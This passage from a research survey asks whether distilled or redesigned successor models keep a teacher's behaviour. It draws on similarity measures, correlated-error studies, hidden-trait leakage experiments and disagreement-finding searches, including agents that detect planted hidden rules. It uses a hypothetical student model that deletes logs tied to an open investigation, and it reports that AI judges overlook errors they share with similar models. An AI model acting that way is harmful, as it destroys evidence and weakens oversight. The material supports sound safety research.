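The effect of architecture depends on the layer. Three quarters of the way through the networks, the gap between the two kinds of pair almost disappeared. The researchers also fitted linear maps from one model's final layer to another's, then used them to identify new texts. Pairs with Mamba were not the weakest on this test, and the best result, 97%, came from Mamba and a transformer. Mamba may hold much the same information, but stretched or rotated differently. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) similarly found that Mamba and Falcon Mamba spread their variance more evenly over many directions than comparable transformers do. Yet Falcon Mamba's unsafe advice usually spread from one field to another much as the transformers' did.

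Researchers can also break the activations into smaller parts and match those. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many of the features have a recognizable meaning, such as a punctuation mark or a topic. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders on small Pythia and Mamba models. They matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens.

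The average correlation between the two architectures was 0.74. It was 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture as well as the seed therefore lowered the correlation by only 0.02, and much of the gap below 1 comes from the autoencoders. The models of both architectures had learned from the same text and used the same tokens, so the result supports the idea that shared training data can make different architectures alike.

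The match was closest for simple features, such as those that respond to a single word or digit, while correlations for more complex features mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues add that autoencoders find only some of a model's features, and that the rare ones they miss may behave differently in different models. A feature for requests that bear on an open investigation would be both complex and rare.

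A newer study, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), has weaker evidence for its claim that 99.98% of a Mamba model's features align with a Pythia feature. The researchers measured the overlap between the tokens that activate each feature and counted anything above 0.35 as aligned. But the best overlap for any feature was 0.411, so even the closest pair were active together on only 41% of the tokens that activated either one. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the scores and did not measure how much overlap unrelated features would have.

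### Do capable models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture or type of data. If so, a successor's new design would matter less as networks improve. Huh and colleagues found, among other evidence, that more capable language models tended to arrange captions more like the way image networks arrange the corresponding pictures.

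Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can appear more similar for purely statistical reasons. One reason is width. If X and Y contain independent random numbers, with n inputs and d neurons each, CKA is about d/(n + d) rather than zero. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons, two unrelated networks would score about 0.5. Depth matters too, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could score high by chance.

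To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture and recalculated the final score many times. They took the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score s to

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative values set to zero. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5. Before this correction, the CKA between language and image models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For neighbour matching it stayed near 0.85, so Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall geometry.

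Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the neighbour result in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The original test used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, and with so few, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions of pairs, an image model might match a picture of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption to one that names the same make. With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection to 15 million. It stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

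Two later papers defend parts of the hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that keeping ten neighbours in a larger collection makes the test stricter, so the fall is at least partly an effect of scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues compared two things at once. Neighbour matching is local and depends only on which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and also depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the inputs of each model by the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree) and counts the links that two models share. More capable models agreed more on this measure too, even after the correction for width and depth. Agreement weakened at both the local and global scales when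 the distances also had to match.

Most of this dispute concerns pictures and text, but a language model's successor will normally be another language model, and the evidence for similarity between language models is much stronger. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ordered the similarities among detailed captions for pictures of the same kind of object, and found correlations of 0.94–0.98 even between model families. They also show that CKA can be a lenient measure. Between image and language models, CKA reached 83–92% of the level found between image models, while a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities reached 51–58%. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA.

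The reply's premise that similar language models represent ordinary text in similar ways is therefore still reasonable, even given the critics' objections. It is harder to infer from this that the models will behave similarly in a rare case.

### A hidden trait in BERT-tiny

Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models*, tested whether overall similarity indicates that a student has acquired a hidden trait. They trained BERT-tiny models on artificial sentences built from a ten-word vocabulary. The teacher learned a public task, judging whether the first two words were the same, and a private task, predicting an arbitrary yes-or-no label calculated from the words. Students learned only from the teacher's outputs on the public task and matched its answers on every validation example.

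The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the private label from each student's activations. They defined leakage as the probe's accuracy minus the 50% expected from guessing. They also calculated CKA twice, once for the whole representation and once for only the direction that best revealed the private label in the teacher.

| Student's starting weights | Distillation data | Global CKA | CKA in the trait direction | Leakage |
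|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained teacher's | same | 0.979 | 0.630 | 0.236 |
| Trained teacher's | different | 0.975 | 0.608 | 0.218 |
| New seed, first student | same | 0.845 | 0.241 | 0.120 |
| New seed, second student | same | 0.922 | 0.207 | 0.133 |
| New seed | different | 0.974 | 0.248 | 0.200 |

With the same data, new seeds reduced leakage by almost half, although global CKA remained at 0.845 or above. Okatan and colleagues conclude that leakage depends on similarity in the trait direction and that global CKA is a poor guide to it. The experiment does show that the global score can be high while scores in one important direction differ greatly, as in the example with two directions.

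The last row fits poorly with the rest of their conclusion. That student had a new seed and a low score in the trait direction, yet its leakage was 0.200, not far below that of the students that started from the teacher's weights. Okatan and colleagues describe leakage in the new-seed students as chance level, but a leakage of 0.200 means the probe was right 70% of the time, and even the values of 0.120 and 0.133 have confidence intervals that exclude zero. Among the three new-seed students, leakage rises with global CKA, though three students are too few to establish a pattern.

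One possible explanation is that the researchers took the trait direction from the teacher's neurons and applied it to the student's. When the student starts from a different seed, its neurons don't correspond to the teacher's, which is the problem CKA was meant to avoid. The student could hold the same information along another direction, which the probe would detect but the trait score would miss.

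The leakage figures are also limited as evidence. The students in the first two rows started as copies of the trained teacher, so they had the trait before distillation began. Their figures show how much of the trait survived distillation, not how much the teacher's outputs passed on. And since the private label depends on the words in the sentence, a probe might partly recover it from any network that represents those words, even one that had never learned from the teacher. None of the conditions included such a network.

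### The same representation, different answers

A model's behaviour also depends on its readout, the later layers that turn a representation into an output. Suppose teacher and student both compute h₁, which is 1 when a user asks for logs to be deleted, and h₂, which is 1 when the request bears on an open investigation. The teacher deletes the logs if h₁ − 2h₂ is positive, and the student deletes them if h₁ is positive. Their representations are identical, so CKA is exactly 1 and every neighbour and feature matches. Their behaviour differs only when they are asked to delete logs and the request bears on an open investigation, in which case the teacher refuses and the student complies. This could easily happen if the student learned about investigations in pretraining but never saw the teacher refuse because of one.

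Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that representation and function can vary independently in two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁x is the representation. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation but not the output. Changing only W₂ alters the output while W₁x stays the same. They also trained a non-linear network on handwritten digits and rearranged its activations for 1,024 of the digits into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer to any training example.

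In their theory, the task determines how a network represents inputs if the network is as robust as possible to random changes in its weights. If training favours such networks, similar representations would be better evidence of similar functions. But neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs imposes this constraint.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task. This seems to contradict the point above, but the paper treats two representations as similar if they are equivalent for reconstructing the input, which is far stricter than a high CKA score. The guarantee also covers only what could be computed from the representations. The student in the example above has all the information it needs to refuse, but its readout doesn't use it.

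### Do the measures predict agreement in outputs?

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a benchmark that tests 24 similarity measures, partly by whether they predict differences in outputs. For each dataset, they trained ten models that differed only in their seeds, then checked whether pairs with more similar final-layer representations also gave more similar probabilities.

In the examples reported in detail, CKA correlated moderately with output similarity. The rank correlation was 0.58 for a network that classifies items in a graph, 0.48 for BERT on film reviews and 0.30 for an image network. For BERT, the best of the 24 measures, which compares the ranking of neighbours, reached only 0.56. CKA did not predict which BERT models would have similar accuracy (rank correlation −0.06).

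Another of the benchmark's tests is more relevant to unfamiliar inputs. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to the training data that revealed the right answer more reliably for some groups of models than for others. They randomized the shortcuts in the test data and checked whether each measure rated models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 for the image and graph networks but only 0.38 for BERT, for which three neighbour-based measures scored 0.64. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT differed in how much they relied on shortcuts, so CKA might well have missed the most important difference between them.

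No similarity measure did consistently well. CKA ranked first overall for language models, eighth for image networks and eleventh for graph networks. Stanton and colleagues' distillation results also suggest caution, because shared random initialization slightly raised CKA without making student models agree with their teacher more often. Internal similarity can still matter for what a model learns next. In Yang and Park's work, student models generalized better after copying a strong network's representation.

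### The score depends on the inputs

Each of these measures compares two models on a particular sample of inputs. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) calculated CKA between 23 open language models on four sets of prompts. The scores from general text agreed relatively poorly with those from school mathematics on which models were alike. Sample size also matters, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator.

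Some of the similarity may be superficial. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a high score on ordinary text can't distinguish models that respond to the same words from models that respond to the same meaning. Gabriel and colleagues saw an example in their own data. Agreement between their models' distances was highest, above 0.9 on average, at the first layer, before the models had done any real processing, because texts that share words start out close together in every model.

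Gabriel and colleagues also tested whether a correspondence between models holds for unfamiliar content. They used ordinary English sentences to rotate the five models' final layers into a common space, then checked whether a new text had the same position in that space whichever model processed it. For commands and lists, which were not used in the fitting, the correct text was the closest match 90% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. For mathematical expressions, the rate was only 30%. They tested only ten texts of each type.

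Adding examples can repair such a failure. When the researchers included program code and other languages in the fitting, accuracy on new texts of those kinds rose from 45% to 84%. But developers who know which kind of request to add can give it to both models and compare the answers instead of inferring behaviour from the representations.

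## Agreement between independently trained models

Researchers have compared the answers of hundreds of models that different developers trained separately. A successor with a new design is in some ways more like one of these models than like a fine-tuned copy of its teacher, so the comparisons give a rough idea of how much it would agree with its teacher before learning from the teacher's outputs.

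### Correcting for accuracy

If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They are therefore right or wrong together on 82% of the questions, so a figure that high isn't enough to show that two models work in similar ways.

Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020 for comparing image networks with people, removes the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define it as

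k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong. c_exp is the share expected from independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, which is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). If the two models above were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap.

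This measure counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. It also ignores how confident they are. Goel and colleagues therefore introduced CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which keeps the same formula but changes its two ingredients. For multiple-choice questions,

c_obs = average over questions of Σ_o p₁(o) p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

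where p₁(o) is the probability that the first model gives to option o, p̄₁ is the average probability it gives to the correct option, and n is the number of options.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and always put all their probability on one option. Each gets 70 right. They are both right on 60 questions and both wrong on 20, and on 12 of those 20 they choose the same wrong option. They therefore give the same answer on 72 questions, so c_obs is 0.72. Independent models with the same accuracy would be expected to agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.52 of the questions, which makes CAPA 0.20/0.48, or about 0.42. If the two models never chose the same wrong option, CAPA would fall to about 0.17. Error consistency would be about 0.52 in both cases.

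A low CAPA score can also mean that the models are unsure. If two identical models give 50% to each of two options on every question, c_obs and c_exp are both 0.5, so CAPA is zero.

### Agreement on unfamiliar pictures

Accuracy usually falls under distribution shift, and agreement tends to fall with it. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured both for hundreds of neural networks, nearly all of them image networks, on more than 20 shifts. They used the probit transform, as Mukherjee and colleagues later did for unsafe advice, and found that the agreement rates of different pairs of networks often lay close to a straight line:

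Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted pictures) = a Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar pictures) + b

The pairs included networks with different architectures and versions of one network from different points in its training. Where the line fitted agreement well, nearly the same line fitted accuracy, so engineers can use it to estimate accuracy on new pictures without labelling them.

A line that fits perfectly can still predict a lot of disagreement. The next table applies Baek and colleagues' slopes and intercepts to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One shift replaces the test images with a newer collection built to reproduce the original test, and the other adds artificial snow to the pictures.

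| Agreement on familiar pictures | Predicted agreement, newer collection | Predicted agreement, snow |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89% | 84% |
| 90% | 81% | 76% |
| 80% | 70% | 65% |

Two networks that disagree on 5% of familiar pictures would disagree on about 16% of the snowy ones. Larger shifts can cause more disagreement. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50, for example, disagreed on about half of the ObjectNet photographs.

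Lower accuracy explains most of the fall in agreement in the snow example. Suppose two networks are each 90% accurate on familiar pictures and agree on 90% of them, which is roughly what Jiang and colleagues' theorem predicts for two runs of the same calibrated procedure. On the snowy pictures, the lines predict 75% accuracy and 76% agreement. If we treat the networks' answers as hard labels, CAPA is 0.47 on the familiar pictures and 0.44 on the snowy ones. The networks therefore keep nearly all of the similarity that their accuracy doesn't explain, which supports the reply, although that similarity was less than halfway to complete agreement even on familiar pictures.

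The line doesn't appear for every shift. For wildlife camera photographs, agreement on familiar images explained only 42% of the variance in agreement on shifted ones, and for images of cancer tissue it explained 23%. Baek and colleagues had no theory of why the line appears where it does. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that none of this earlier work gives conditions under which separately trained models will agree.

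Architectures that share a line may also make different mistakes, because the line describes how often two networks agree, not which pictures they agree on. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) measured how closely different networks' errors on distorted pictures matched people's errors. By this measure, convolutional networks resembled one another more than they resembled transformers.

### The same line for pretrained models

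*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the finding to pretrained models. Language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, pretrained on different collections of text, all lay on the same line after fine-tuning for question answering or text classification. Fine-tuning seems important, since the relationship was weak among saved versions of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model that had not been fine-tuned for the task.

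The researchers also fine-tuned many copies of a single base model, changing one source of randomness at a time. When only the order or the selection of the training examples varied, the copies agreed almost as often on shifted inputs as on familiar ones. Their accuracy still fell, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. When each copy started with a new random output layer, agreement fell about as much as accuracy did. The contrast was weaker when the researchers trained all the weights instead of only the output layer. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT, which handled swapped sentences so differently from one another, also started with new random output layers.

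This is good evidence that lightly fine-tuned models with a shared base keep agreeing on unfamiliar inputs, provided they also start with the same output layer. Text-generating language models normally keep their pretrained output layer, so a student that shares its teacher's base may well meet this condition, but a successor with a new base can't.

### Pretraining data and architecture

A successor with a new base might still learn from the same text as its teacher. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how much this matters, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). They measured each checkpoint's loss on several bodies of text and on standard tests. As a model improves, its losses on two of these move together along a curve:

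L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest values they can reach with a given kind of training data, and K and κ set the shape of the curve.

The researchers then changed one training feature at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Changing the pretraining text moved the models to a clearly different curve. Even removing duplicates from a body of text shifted the curve slightly. Replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba made very little difference, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will perform about equally well on the tests. They suggest that common designs may have very similar inductive biases.

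That suggestion is close to the reply's central premise, but a loss is only an average. Yang and Park's small networks generalized very differently despite nearly equal pretraining losses. The curve also fitted Mamba's loss on a science test where the model's accuracy never rose above chance, so two models on the same curve may not be able to do the same things.

So the loss curves are good evidence that architecture has little effect on how average performance carries over from one kind of text to another. They don't show whether models trained on the same data but with different architectures give the same answers.

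### Similarity among released language models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to directly compare the answers of 130 released language models to two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models were more alike, and on one of the question sets this held in all 14 subjects. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions than on easier ones, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the trend.

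Goel and colleagues also tested whether a different architecture makes a model less similar to others. They compared the seven-billion-parameter Falcon3 Mamba and its transformer counterpart from the same developer with Llama and Mistral transformers whose accuracy was within five percentage points of Falcon3 Mamba's. They tested both base models and instruction-tuned versions, which developers have fine-tuned to follow users' requests.

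| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

The two Falcon3 models are the most similar pair of base models, despite their different architectures. A shared developer, and probably shared data, mattered more than a shared architecture. But architecture still seems to matter, because the Falcon3 transformer is closer than Falcon3 Mamba to both of the outside transformers, Llama and Mistral. After instruction tuning, the Falcon3 transformer is closer to Llama and Mistral than to Falcon3 Mamba. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data, which would explain why all the similarity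 scores rise, but not why they rise most between transformers. It is hard to conclude more because the comparison includes only one state-space model.

The base models' scores are all close to zero, so these models agreed little more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The scores may be low partly because the models were uncertain, since CAPA gives low scores to models that spread their probability over several options. The same effect may exaggerate the increase after instruction tuning. Ding (2026) notes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that such training can make a model concentrate its probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. The rise in similarity with capability is less open to this doubt, because Goel and colleagues also found it when they used only each model's chosen answer.

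### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of accuracy by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 349 models and about 12,000 questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For another 71 models and a different set of questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

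Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate which characteristics go with shared errors. In the larger collection, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6 points. Based on the coefficients, two models that are each two standard deviations more accurate than average would agree on errors about 15 points more often, roughly the same increase as from sharing both a developer and an architecture. The regression did not include training data, so developer and architecture may partly stand in for it. All the characteristics together explained about a third of the variation in agreement between pairs.

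A shared base can have a much larger effect. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. One of them also processes images and is probably based on a closely related language model.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that aren't especially similar can share more errors than random choice would predict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, which accounts for how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. An error that all models share then doesn't count as extra agreement between any two of them. Which baseline is better depends on the purpose. Such errors matter to a developer who wants to know only whether a student will agree with its teacher, but they don't show that the two agree because they are especially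 similar.

Another problem with multiple-choice tests is that models may prefer the same answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models beyond differences in overall skill. When Ali rotated the options, the largest pattern followed the answer letter, and it depended mainly on one small Llama model. Bao's converted student similarly kept choosing "A".

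Open-ended questions avoid this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities, which they could get wrong by any amount. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83 across 105 pairs of models, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. For single answers on the study's four datasets, errors had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 when both answers came from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. So different models share a good deal of error, but much less than two answers from the same model do.

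The correlation between forecast errors reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is weak evidence that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini reason alike. Each model estimated the probability of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three act like one forecaster with some noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model, so the errors can be highly correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

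### How often a model repeats another's mistake

For a teacher and student, we would like to know how likely the student is to repeat a particular mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

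p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

One study used probes on 15 open models from five families to read each model's verdict on a claim from its activations. With one type of probe, the correlation ρ averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At these correlations, if each model accepts 20% of false claims, both models in a pair would accept 9.8% of them when they come from the same family and 8.2% when they don't. When one model accepts a false claim, the other would then have a 49% chance of accepting it too if they come from the same family, and a 41% chance otherwise.

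The measured difference was even smaller. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of probe, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9% respectively. Knowing that two models belong to the same family therefore gives little indication of whether they will share a particular mistake. Gorbett and colleagues were concerned with a different use of these models, checking each other's work, for which even this much overlap is a problem.

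The same concern applies when a model compares a teacher's and a student's free-text answers. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after correcting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A teacher that grades its own student may overlook mistakes that they share.

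### Learning from a different model's answers

Goel and colleagues also trained models on other models' answers, which is closer to distillation. They used 12 pairs of language models and 15 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each pair and task, they trained the smaller model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained the larger model, usually from another family, as the student on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels.

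The most informative examples are those on which the teacher and the comparison model disagreed. On its training examples, the student followed the two about equally. It was right 59% of the time when only the teacher was right and 56% when only the comparison model was right. On new examples, the figures were 42% and 72%. Each question had only two answers, so the student followed its teacher on 42% of the new examples where only the teacher was right and 28% of those where only the comparison model was right.

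On new examples, the student tended to answer like the model that shared its base rather than like its teacher. Goel and colleagues describe this as falling back on its initial priors. Part of the effect comes from the training method, which also rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident predictions. The teacher was also weaker than the student, which is unusual in distillation. Even so, the result is a warning that when a successor has a new base, its own pretraining may determine what it does on inputs the teacher's answers don't cover.

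### From exam questions to dispositions

This evidence is encouraging for a successor's developers because they control some of the factors that seem to matter most. They can reuse the teacher's pretraining text and post-training data even if they change the architecture. The Falcon3 results and the loss curves suggest that data matter at least as much as the choice between a transformer and a state-space model. The evidence is stronger for pretraining data, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied deliberately, than for post-training data, whose effect Goel and colleagues inferred from released models that differed in many other ways.

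But nearly all these comparisons use questions that have a right answer. Separate models often agree on such questions because their training data contains the same facts, and some of their shared mistakes may come from equally widespread misconceptions. The log-deleting assistant's exception for investigations is partly its developer's choice, since the developer could want it to refuse to delete the logs, or to delete them and notify someone. Two capable models could both understand investigations and why the logs matter, and still respond differently because their developers chose differently. Rising agreement on science and law questions is therefore weak evidence that models are also becoming more alike in what they are disposed to do.

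Reusing the post-training data would help a new model learn the exception if the data contain it or enough related cases to infer it. If the teacher acquired the exception by accident, from an unusual combination of starting weights and data order, training on the same data might not reproduce it.

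## Searching for inputs on which teacher and student disagree

A developer who has both the teacher and the student can give them the same prompts and compare their responses, instead of inferring their agreement from that of other models. The developer can choose prompts at random or search for ones on which the two are likely to differ.

### What random testing can rule out

Suppose the models disagree on a share p of the prompts that arise in ordinary use. The probability that n randomly chosen prompts show no disagreement is

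(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If teacher and student disagree on a randomly drawn prompt with probability p, the chance of finding no disagreement in n such prompts falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n prompts without a disagreement, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

If the teacher and student agree on all 10,000 prompts, the upper bound on their disagreement rate is 0.03%. At 10 million uses a day, that allows up to 3,000 disagreements daily. The developer would need about 30 million prompts to have a 95% chance of including even one request like the log-deleting assistant's, which comes up once in ten million.

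The bound also applies only to the kind of use the prompts came from. If the company becomes involved in a lawsuit, requests to delete logs under investigation may become a thousand times as common, and the earlier test does not bound the new rate.

A model that samples its responses can also misbehave only occasionally on the same prompt. Pernice and Aranguri point out in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that a harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million responses will rarely surface in testing. They estimate such rates for a small Qwen model by blending it with a less safe version of itself, which requires a thirtieth of the usual number of responses. Studying a given situation therefore takes fewer responses, but someone still has to choose the situation.

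### Following the difference

A guided search looks for the input on which the two models differ most:

x* = argmax D(T(x), S(x)), for x in P

T(x) and S(x) are the teacher's and student's outputs, D is a measure of how much they differ, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and P is the set of plausible inputs.

The two-weight example from the theory section shows why this can work much better than random testing. The teacher's weights were (1, 0.2) and the student's were (1, 0), so the squared difference between their outputs is 0.04x₂². The two models agree on every prompt without the rare feature x₂, so testing a million of those prompts would not expose the difference. But if the search starts from an input with a small nonzero x₂, following the gradient of the squared difference increases x₂, leading to inputs where the models disagree more. Training the student on such inputs corrects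 its second weight.

The search succeeds because the difference between teacher and student grows gradually. But if a teacher refuses only when a request mentions both an investigation and a certain kind of court order, its outputs on other requests may show no sign of this, and a guided search would then do no better than a random one. The search also fails if P is too wide, because it returns gibberish on which disagreement does no harm, or if P is too narrow to include the rare situation where the two models disagree.

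### A generator that seeks mismatches

In *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, Micaelli and Storkey (2019) built a search like this into distillation. They wanted to train a student without any of the teacher's data, so a third network, the generator, produced all the pictures. The procedure has five steps.

1. Take a trained teacher, and start the student and the generator from random weights.
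2. Feed the generator lists of 100 random numbers, which it turns into pictures. Show the pictures to both teacher and student.
3. Adjust the generator once to increase the divergence Σ_i t_i log(t_i/s_i), where t_i and s_i are the probabilities that teacher and student give to class i.
4. Keep the pictures fixed and adjust the student ten times to reduce the divergence.
5. Repeat with new random numbers, 80,000 times in the experiments on CIFAR-10.

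The student keeps correcting the mismatches, so the generator has to keep finding new ones. Its pictures began as coarse textures and soon became fine patterns that mean little to a person. The teacher still gave its top answer a probability of about 0.8 on average, while the student gave its own top answer only about 0.3.

The resulting student, trained without any real photographs, correctly classified 94.1% of test photographs of house numbers, compared with 95.9% for a student distilled on the full set of real pictures. On CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy was 83.7%, well below its teacher's 94.7%.

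Micaelli and Storkey then compared teacher and student near the boundaries between classes. They took a real picture that both networks classified the same way and changed it step by step until the student put it in another class. At each step they recorded the probability each network assigned to the new class. For the student distilled in the ordinary way, the two probabilities differed by an average of 0.64 on house numbers and 0.68 on CIFAR-10. For the student trained on the generator's pictures, the differences were 0.09 and 0.22.

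So after ordinary distillation, the student still disagreed with its teacher on images very close to real pictures, and the search removed many of these disagreements. The test favours the second student because the changes to the images resemble the patterns it trained on. Such changes would also rarely occur in real photographs, so a developer might reasonably care more about the student's lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.

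The method is harder to use with text. In *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020), a simple generator produced only repeated common words. After pretraining and a change to its objective, it produced varied nonsense. Training on this nonsense raised a student's accuracy from 56.3% to 65.1% on a test of whether one sentence implies another. A student can evidently learn something about its teacher from nonsense, but such text is unlikely to show how either model would respond to a request about an investigation.

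### Earlier searches for disagreement

Software engineers use the same idea in differential testing. They run two programs on the same inputs and look for different results, so they don't need to know the right result in advance. Etemadi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) automated this with a tool called Mokav, which gives a language model two versions of a program and an example input. The model proposes a new input and revises it based on what happens when the programs run.

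Vision researchers developed two related methods. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) starts with an image of random noise and gradually alters it until two networks classify it differently. People then classify the image, and at least one network must disagree with them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, instead search a large collection of unlabelled photographs for those on which two classifiers disagree most, which they call a maximum discrepancy competition. This keeps the inputs realistic but can find only disagreements that occur in the collection. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) later applied the method to language models.

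In these competitions, people have to decide which model is right. When a student is supposed to copy its teacher, the teacher's answer is the standard, so people only have to judge whether a difference matters.

### Agents that write the prompts

A language model can do the searching. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent writes prompts, sends them to two models, reads the responses and decides what to try next. It has at most ten turns and can request up to five responses at a time. Its instructions are to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise.

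For each of three pairs of Gemini models, 50 runs of the agent produced nearly 50 findings, and the ones the researchers spot-checked held up. Some concerned safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when refusing requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. Others were trivial, such as Gemini 3 Flash's habit of naming heroes Elias Thorne. When the agent compared a model with itself, it seldom reported a difference.

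The researchers also planted differences by giving one copy of a model a hidden rule. When the rule was to answer in French if the prompt had fewer than 30 words, the agent reported in one run that the model used French for prompts under about 175 characters, which is nearly right. But the agent was generally better at identifying what had changed than which prompts triggered the change. When the rule reversed the model's usual indentation of Python code if the prompt mentioned an animal, the agent reported the indentation in one run but not the animals. An agent comparing the log-deleting assistant with its student might likewise report that the student is more willing to delete things, but not mention investigations.

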